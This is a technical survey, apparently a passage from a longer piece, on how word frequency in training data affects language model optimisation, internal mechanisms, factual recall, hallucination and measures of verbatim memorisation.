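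Sign descent uses only the direction of each slope and ignores its size:

w ← w − η × sign(slope)

Multiplying a slope by π_i doesn't change its sign, so sign descent moves the weights for a rare word as fast as those for a common one. But once a weight is within one step of its best value, it keeps jumping back and forth across it, so the learning rate must be small and suit the planned length of training. With a well-chosen rate, the number of steps needed for Zipfian data grows only as √d. Adding up the errors in the model for a vocabulary of 30,000 words shows that gradient descent needs about 3,600 steps to remove 90% of the removable loss, while sign descent needs about 200. On word pairs from real web text, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, both methods came close to the predicted curves.

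Sign descent is a simplified stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models over most of the past decade. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's slope and a running average v of its square, and updates the weight by

w ← w − η × m / √v

Adam's ratio m/√v is 1 whether the slope stays at 0.001 or at 0.1. Adam therefore largely removes the effect of a slope's size, as sign descent does.

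Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, observed the difference in a real network. They trained a small GPT-2 language model and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam improved on all of them. They saw the same pattern with images when they added about 10,000 new classes of five pictures each to the ten classes of handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 pictures each. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent's performance.

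It is less clear how much of Adam's overall advantage comes from rare words. Kunstner and colleagues did not claim that rare words were the only cause. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that plain gradient descent handled rare tokens when batches were small, but fell behind Adam on tokens of every frequency when batches were large. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam keeps its advantage even when the vocabulary is small or has no long tail. But *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) proves, for a minimal model, that gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly and that sign descent needs fewer steps. It is therefore well established that full-batch gradient descent learns rare words slowly, but this does not fully explain why Adam works better.

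Adam doesn't treat all words alike either. When the context-free scores are trained on small random batches, a rare word is missing from most of them, and the slope from each of those batches slightly lowers the word's score. When the word does appear, the slope raises its score by much more. In gradient descent, the many small changes and the few large ones balance at the correct frequency. Sign descent makes all the changes the same size, so the score of any word that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling. Adam's memory of past slopes reduces this error but doesn't necessarily remove it. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) examines the problem in Adam and several related optimisers.

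The average loss can fall while predictions of rare words get worse. Kim trained models that differed only in vocabulary size. Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the average loss from 3.179 to 3.136, because the models became better at predicting the 2,500 most common words, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from about 11.2 to 13.4.

### From single words to longer contexts

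Language models learn the frequencies of single words first, then which words follow one another, and then what follows longer sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram model uses only the overall frequency of each word, a bigram model also uses the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The linear bigram model suggests that this order arises because a network can learn what follows a context only when that context occurs, and longer contexts generally occur less often.

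In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five models with 124 million weights each and saved copies during training. Before training, the models produced random words. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their continuations contained the phrase "of the first". At about that point, the models' predictions were closest to those of a unigram model. They later came closest to those of bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. The models also learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones and were less likely to get worse at them later.

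The same order appears in different kinds of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 saved copies of models with three different designs and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. They used only three quantities to predict the probability that each model gave to a word: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words. When frequency had the most influence, these quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance. Later in training, frequency mattered less and 5-gram probability mattered more, particularly in the larger models, but the three quantities still explained at least half of the variance in the largest models.

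Late in training, the models still gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram statistics alone would predict. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as too much weight on frequency. Some of that weight may be sensible, though, because the 5-gram estimate is unreliable when the four preceding words rarely appear together in the training data. A good predictor should then rely partly on how common each word is.

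### Where a trained model holds word frequency

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate between layers of attention and layers of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in a token's vector and adds a vector of its own. The output layer then computes the scores. It has a stored vector u_i, called an output embedding, for every token in the vocabulary, and it multiplies this by the final vector h. In some models the network first adds a learned vector b, which is the same in every context, so the score of token i is

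z_i = u_i · (h + b) = u_i · h + u_i · b

The second term depends only on the token, so it is a natural place to store frequency. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that it holds this information in GPT-2 and in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. In the smallest GPT-2, u_i · b had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. The researchers then removed b and measured how far the model's average predictions were from the word frequencies in its training data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 and to 0.34 in the next size up, but only to 0.17 in the two largest. With b in place, the larger models matched the word frequencies just as well as the smallest, so they must hold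 most of this information elsewhere.

Fine-tuning changes the stored frequencies. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on summaries of machine learning papers. The correlation between u_i · b and the word frequencies in those summaries rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with the word frequencies in the original training data fell only slightly, to 0.73.

Individual neurons also adjust for word frequency. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for these neurons in the last layer of three models with up to about a billion weights. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test while holding constant the part of the model's output scores that rises and falls with the logarithm of word frequency. If most of the effect disappeared, the neuron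 worked mainly by changing how strongly the model favoured common words.

These neurons help regulate the model's confidence. When the model is unsure of the next word, its predictions move closer to the overall word frequencies. One neuron that contributes to this unexpectedly lowers the scores of common words and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model would otherwise predict common words more often than they occur, so moving closer to the true frequencies means favouring common words less.

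*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports another mechanism in many recent models. A few coordinates of the final vector take extreme values, which the output layer converts into higher scores for frequent tokens. The other coordinates can together outweigh these few when a rarer word fits the context better.

Frequency information is also present at the start of the network. Frequent and rare words lie in different regions of word-vector space, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the link with frequency is strongest in the lower layers and fades towards the top. This link is only a correlation. The evidence for the output vector b and the last-layer neurons is stronger, because altering them changed the predictions.

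*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the neurons that handle rare words as coordinated but scattered across the network. It also cites evidence that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, harms rare tokens most. This is probably because the penalty shrinks the weights at every step, while the examples that would restore them are rare.

### How often two names must appear together

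Frequency also affects the form in which a network stores facts. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the musician to the trumpet. For some relations, one simple formula approximates this step for nearly every subject:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject in a middle layer, o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, and W and b are the same for the whole relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated when such linear representations appear. For about 25 relations, they counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text. They tested each formula by using it to edit subject vectors, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, and recorded how often the edits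 worked.

The success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,100 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and about 4,400 for the 1-billion-weight version. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear representations at that point, so the count mattered rather than the stage of training. The two larger models had lower thresholds, which suggests that the threshold depends on model size, but three models are too few to be sure.

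A model can state a fact correctly without storing it in this form. The 7-billion-weight OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data.

Merullo and colleagues also used this link in reverse, to estimate how often a name appears in unpublished training data. They trained a statistical model on OLMo to predict a name's frequency from the quality of the linear representations, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates for the answers were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based only on the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the right answers, and 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% against 41%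 for both alternatives. Estimates of how often two names occur together were little better than guessing the average.

The method's estimate for a single name can be badly wrong. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The estimates also need a correction for the total amount of training text, which an outsider may not know. The method can still give a rough idea of how well a collection covers a subject.

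### Choosing the more familiar name

A model can also use word frequency as a shortcut for answering questions. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two countries or people. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model that picks the more frequent name will answer France, which appears about three times as often in the training text they used, although Brazil is about 15 times as large. The shortcut is often right because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. The logarithms of area and frequency had a correlation of 0.62.

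The models had 163 million weights and were trained for 7,560 steps, in two passes over about a billion tokens. Models of this size don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues added sentences that stated the right answer in the same wording as the test questions. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the data.

At each saved checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's choices from three factors: which name had appeared more often in the training data so far, which name came first in the question, and which answer was right. They then left out each factor in turn. The more accuracy the prediction lost without a factor, the more that factor explained the model's behaviour.

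| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by 1,000 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | the same | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | the same | short phase | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

Step 200 was the first checkpoint after training began, so the true peak may have come earlier. The frequency phase was the same without any comparison sentences, so ordinary text was enough to produce it. In the position phase, a model mostly chose the first name in the question, or mostly the second, whatever the names were. To check that the final phase was more than memorisation, the researchers trained another model with 1% comparison sentences and held back a fifth of the country pairs. The model learned to compare the held-back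 pairs about as well as the others.

To test whether uneven frequencies cause the first phase, the researchers kept the comparison sentences at 0.1% and changed how often the countries appeared. In the ordinary text and the comparison sentences separately, they either kept the natural, roughly Zipfian frequencies or made all countries appear about equally often. Both country tasks (area and economic output) had a strong frequency phase when the ordinary text had natural frequencies. The phase was much weaker when the ordinary text had even frequencies, and it almost disappeared when the comparison sentences also had even frequencies. In that last condition, the models also learned the correct comparison earliest and relied on it most.

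On a third task, comparing people's birth years, the comparison sentences mattered more than the ordinary text. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text mentions individual people much less often than countries. The experiment is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the shortcut. Its one weakness is that the researchers had to select different passages to even out the mentions, which also changed the topics in the training text.

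They then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2, a later generation of OLMo, using models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. This time they added no comparison sentences. When comparing countries by area, all four models went through a brief frequency phase and then a position phase. The two smaller models never left the position phase. The 13-billion-weight model began to compare correctly after about 1 trillion tokens and finished with 74% accuracy. The 32-billion-weight model began after about 400 billion tokens and finished with 85%.

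The clearest sign of a shortcut comes from the largest model's first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens. Frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the nine comparison tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. Because this checkpoint came fairly late, Chan and colleagues also retrained the 1-billion-weight model from scratch for 1,000 steps. Frequency was the leading factor in seven of the nine tasks at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards.

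The researchers did not change the training data of the OLMo 2 models, so these results show the same sequence at a larger scale but do not prove that word frequencies caused it. In the small models, where they did control the data, the influence of frequency never fully disappeared. Even late in training, those models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

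## How word frequency affects a trained model's answers

Word frequency affects a trained model's answers to arithmetic problems, factual questions and simple puzzles. The causes are harder to establish than the effects, because common words differ from rare ones in other ways. People write more about the things that common words name, and questions about those things may be easier.

### Common and rare numbers

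Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave GPT-J problems such as 24 times 18. The model's training text is public, so they could count how often each number occurred in it. They put a few solved examples before each question, then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. With two examples, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the least common numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

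Adding solved examples helped most with the common numbers. In one task, the researchers replaced the word "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 8% to 26% and widened the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers from 18 percentage points to 39.

GPT-J's accuracy at multiplying by 23 and by 24 differed by more than 20 points, although a general procedure for multiplication should work about as well for both. This suggests that the model had no such procedure, but not that frequency caused the errors. Many of the most common numbers below 100 are small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 by any method. Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim. They also found no gap between common and rare numbers on one task, converting decades to years, which only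 requires adding a zero. After eight examples, GPT-J was almost perfect at this on all numbers.

### Facts with few supporting documents

There is better evidence of a cause for factual questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, these documents mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is a rough measure, because when the researchers read a sample of the documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

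Human accuracy offers one check on whether the rarer questions were simply harder. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them. The comparison therefore measures how hard the questions are to answer by reading, rather than how hard the facts are to remember.

In a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents in the training collection, deleted all of those documents (about 30% of the collection), and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full collection on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

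The documents therefore cause the model to know the answer, but deleting them removes the information as well as the words. Another result suggests that the information matters more than the words. When fewer than five documents contained both names, the frequency of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy, so a frequently mentioned name does not seem to help much if hardly any text states the fact.

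Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to reach competitive accuracy on rare facts. Given the results of newer models, this forecast looks too pessimistic (see the section on reasoning below).

### Improbable answers

Frequency can also affect tasks that require no knowledge of the world. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

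The task has only one right answer, so its probability as a piece of English should not matter. Bayes' rule suggests why it does:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. If a model reads the code imperfectly, some wrong answers remain possible. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 50 times as probable in that sentence. The product of the two factors then favours the wrong word by 5 to 1.

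GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13 places. When the shift was 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the message. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, so GPT-4 was trained on far more examples of it.

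The decoding rule is the same for probable and improbable answers, so a difference in the rule cannot explain these results. However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of word frequency, because a jumbled sentence can be very improbable even if all its words are common.

Models can also default to a word's more common meaning. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a guess about where Alex is. In written American English, about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something similar. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2's internal vectors for "must" with a typical vector for each sense. In sentences without context, this method correctly identified 99% of the obligations but only 8% of the guesses. With a preceding sentence that made the meaning clear, it identified 97% of both. RoBERTa, which reads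 the words on both sides, did well even without the extra sentence. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so it probably relied on the more common sense because it had not yet reached the words that show which sense is meant.

### What reasoning changes

Later models often write out intermediate steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in this way. It did much better than the models tested before on rare versions of tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as well as from the first. But its accuracy on coded messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

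Frequency can still affect a model that scores highly. Although o1-preview was equally accurate on common and rare kinds of acronym, it used far more reasoning tokens for the rare kind. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model was more accurate at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order. The model dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how accurate current models are. Counting reasoning tokens is still a useful way to measure the effect of frequency on any model that gets nearly everything right.

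*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the answer after reading the original passage up to where the answer appears, or after reading the passage with a question at the end. It counted as knowing the fact if it could answer four questions without the passage: two wordings each of a question from subject to answer and a question from answer to subject.

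GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the stored popular facts but only 63% of the stored rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recalling them.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to have stored a fact, but all four to know it. If the tests were independent and a model passed each one 95% of the time for popular facts and 90% for rare ones, it would have stored 99.8% of the popular facts and 99% of the rare ones, but would know only 81% and 66%. A small difference in reliability would then look like a large difference in recall. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates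 the effect, but the two gaps are still not directly comparable.

The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret because the questions are the same with and without it. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. The two rates should be closer if reasoning worked mainly by producing good guesses.

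Page views measure what people read, not what a model was trained on, and even an obscure Wikipedia page is fairly prominent compared with most of the web. The study therefore doesn't show that current models have stored nearly everything in the long tail.

### Training text that resembles the test

The strongest evidence about word frequencies across a whole data set comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the words in a training collection match those in a test. If Q(w) is word w's share of the test and P(w) its share of the training text, the unigram cross-entropy is

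UCE(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) log₂ P(w)

A lower UCE means the test's words are more common in the training text. If each of those words became half as common there, the UCE would rise by one bit. The UCE ignores word order.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on up to four collections of web text, using the same training procedure throughout. On ten multiple-choice and text-completion tests, models trained on collections with lower UCE were generally more accurate, even where the collections' reputations suggested otherwise. For example, models trained on C4, an older collection, outperformed those trained on two newer ones on a test of physical common sense and a test of plausible story endings, and C4 had the lower UCE on both tests.

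These collections also differ in topic and quality, so the researchers next varied the match within a single collection. They ranked its documents by how much each raised or lowered the UCE for seven tests combined. They kept the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% and trained models with 1.34 billion weights on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

In the DCLM collection, average accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly as UCE fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit. The correlation was −0.997, though over only five selections. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. In a second collection, FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit. Keeping only the best-matching fifth lowered UCE from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%. Most of the gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth.

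The presence of test questions in the selected documents explains only a small part of the gain over a random selection. The researchers removed DCLM documents that shared long phrases with the tests, then selected and trained again, and the gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

The experiment shows that choosing documents by their words improves scores on tests that use those words, but not that the word counts alone are responsible. A document with the vocabulary of a school science test is probably about science, so the selection also changes which facts and kinds of writing the model is trained on. Separating these effects would require changing how often words occur while keeping the content fixed, for example by replacing words with synonyms.

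The scoring method may also contribute. In these tests, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so familiar wording can directly raise an option's chance of being chosen. UCE did not predict the ranking of collections on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The researchers also studied mainly base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

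### Improbable sentences and wrong judgements

A model can find a sentence improbable without misjudging it. This distinction explains why grammar tests are less sensitive to rare words than the earlier results might suggest. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, that is, if

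margin = log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical)

is positive. Suppose the log probabilities are −30 and −33. If rarer words lower both by 20, they become −50 and −53, and the margin is still 3. The penalty for rare words cancels out because both sentences contain them. It does not cancel when a model has to say whether France or Brazil is larger, because the two answers are themselves words of different frequency.

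White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* with 67 types of grammatical contrast. For each type, they generated 1,000 sentence pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words. Most of the very rare words occur less than once in six million words of text. A pair with rare words might contrast "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" with "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

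Every base model assigned steadily lower probabilities to the grammatical sentences as the words became rarer. Log probability fell by an average of 2.58 per word, which in natural logarithms makes each word about 13 times less probable. Yet accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for very rare words than for common ones, depending on the model.

The models were not relying much on familiar word combinations either. In the pairs with common words, 18% of the combinations of closely linked words, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large collection of American English. In the pairs with very rare words, 86% never occurred.

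Accuracy fell by more than the average on pairs where the contrast depends on a particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical but the same sentence with "lolled" is not, because "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. Accuracy on this type of pair fell by 14 points. It also fell on pairs that depend on whether a rare noun refers to a man or a woman. Accuracy mostly held steady where word endings showed the grammar. It sometimes rose there, because common words can be ambiguous ("bags" can be a verb or a noun).

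These losses may arise because a model that has seldom read a word such as "loll" lacks evidence about how people use it, and not because rarity interferes with grammar. People also had more trouble with rare words. On the types of pair where models did worse with rarer words, three native speakers could not decide on 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of those with very rare words. Some of the generated sentences were also unclear. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, the decline on these types was 6.7 points across all pairs and 4.2 points across the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended answer.

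Asking a model which sentence is grammatical can give a very different result from comparing the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability only 59% of the time, but chose it 88% of the time when asked. Fine-tuning had made the probability of a sentence on its own a poor measure of how well the model could judge grammar.

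Older models show much larger differences. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested the largest GPT-2 model on subject-verb agreement. It was 96% accurate on sentences with common words and 71% accurate on those with rare words. When it could also look up similar passages in a store of training text, its accuracy on rare words rose to 83%. Comparing the two studies does not show how much models have improved, however, because they chose their sentences differently. White and Arase generated common and rare sentences from the same templates, while Liu and Kim sorted existing sentences by frequency, so their common and rare sentences may differ in other ways.

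### Facts seen exactly once

For some facts, frequency in the training data limits how accurate a base model can be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears just once, then by their argument a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

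The argument uses the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many facts it has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many people in a sample appear only once, the next person drawn from the same source is quite likely to be new. The share of the sample made up of people who appear once is a good estimate of that probability. The argument doesn't assume that the model forgets facts it has seen once.

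A model can only guess the birthday of a person who isn't in its training data, and a guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this. If the training text usually gives a date where a birthday is expected, a model that often declined to give one would have a higher loss.

For N training examples, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

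error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, one takes all the answers whose probability under the model exceeds a small threshold, and compares their total probability with their total share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

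The correction terms matter for small data sets. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million birthday statements and about 18% for 100 million.

The proof assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no errors, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and varied wording to make models answer wrongly more often. But many real facts follow patterns that a model can use to do better than chance. For example, a person's name gives clues to their nationality.

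The limit applies to base models because they are usually well calibrated. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, which raises δ, so errors are no longer guaranteed. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often fail to teach this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing improves the score.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or the option to decline to answer, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with simple bigram models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration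 also rose, which is consistent with the formula.

They found an effect in the same direction when they fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. The biographies were random, so those that appeared often were not inherently easier to learn. However, the training set had a fixed size, so a set with more repetition also described fewer people.

Miao and Kearns also reduced errors by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Late in the training of one small model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, and its false statements fell by about 40%. Two GPT-2 models, however, made fewer false statements when the repetition came early than when it came late.

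### Tokens almost absent from training

A token can be in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever occur in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, from character sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. If they then filter that text or train on a different collection, some tokens may almost disappear.

The training rule shows what happens to such a token. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the output embedding of token i by

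−η × (p_i − y_i) × h

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token, h is the final vector, and y_i is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0. Every step therefore pushes its embedding away from the current final vector, and the model learns never to produce it. All the absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their embeddings tend to become similar.

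Many models also have a separate set of vectors for input tokens. The vector for a token that never appears in the training input gets no useful updates and stays close to its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay. When a user types the token, the later layers receive a vector they never learned to process.

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that versions of GPT-3 could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token. A model asked to repeat it might answer "distribute". Sander Land and Max Bartolo later searched for such tokens systematically in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens known to be unused, then checked these candidates by asking the model to repeat them. They found undertrained tokens in many models.

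A model that fails to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" can copy an invented name if the name breaks into familiar tokens. Repeating one token is no harder than repeating another, so difficulty is not a plausible explanation for the failure, although it was for multiplication.

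## How verbatim memorisation is measured

Nobody can yet examine a large model and point to the weights that hold a given paragraph. As Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, even the people who train these models typically don't know what the models retain or where. Researchers therefore infer memorisation from the text a model produces or from the probabilities it assigns, since a model that has memorised a passage verbatim gives its exact wording an unusually high probability. Deciding how high the probability has to be is difficult, because a good model also gives a high probability to text that is easy to predict.

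### Planted test strings

One way round this is to plant text that no model could predict. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues added random strings, which they called canaries, to the training data. They then checked whether the trained model preferred a planted string to others of the same form. Their measure, exposure, is

exposure(s) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(s)

Here |R| is the number of strings the researchers could have planted, and rank(s) is the planted string's position when all of them are sorted from most to least probable under the model.

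Suppose the planted sentence is "The access code is 4827", with 10,000 possible codes. The code's exposure is 13.3 bits if it ranks first, 6.6 bits if it ranks 100th and 1 bit if it ranks 5,000th. If the model learned nothing about the code, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least e bits is about 2 to the power of −e. An exposure of 10 bits or more would occur about once in a thousand trials. A nine-digit number has a billion candidates, so Carlini and colleagues estimated its rank from a sample.

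The test is well controlled because the inserted code was chosen at random. But it works only for strings planted before training, and models may not memorise random digits the way they memorise ordinary prose. Exposure also doesn't measure how likely the model is to output the string. A code could rank first with a probability of only 0.0002 if all the others had slightly less than 0.0001.

### Continuing a passage from the training data

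Greedy extraction tests whether a model has memorised real passages from its training data. Researchers give the model the first part of a passage, often 50 tokens, and have it continue with the most probable token at every step. If the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. The test takes little compute, and developers often report its results when they release a model.

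Greedy extraction's yes-or-no result can mislead in both directions. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 49 of the 50 steps, but at the other step gives it 0.45 and a wrong token 0.55. Greedy extraction always fails, although picking tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce the exact passage in about 27% of attempts. If every right token instead has a probability of 0.6, greedy extraction always succeeds, but random picking would produce the passage only about 8 times in a trillion attempts.

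Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no with the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(continuation | prompt) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Each factor is the probability of the right token given the prompt and all the right tokens before it. One run of the model over the passage gives every factor, so researchers don't need to generate any text.

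Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They used Llama 1 13B, an older open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, and sampled each token from the 40 most probable. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven attempts, but greedy extraction did not produce it. Two other continuations, with probabilities of about 0.148 and 0.067, differed only slightly from the original. The three had a combined probability of 0.358, so counting only exact matches would miss more than half of the extraction risk.

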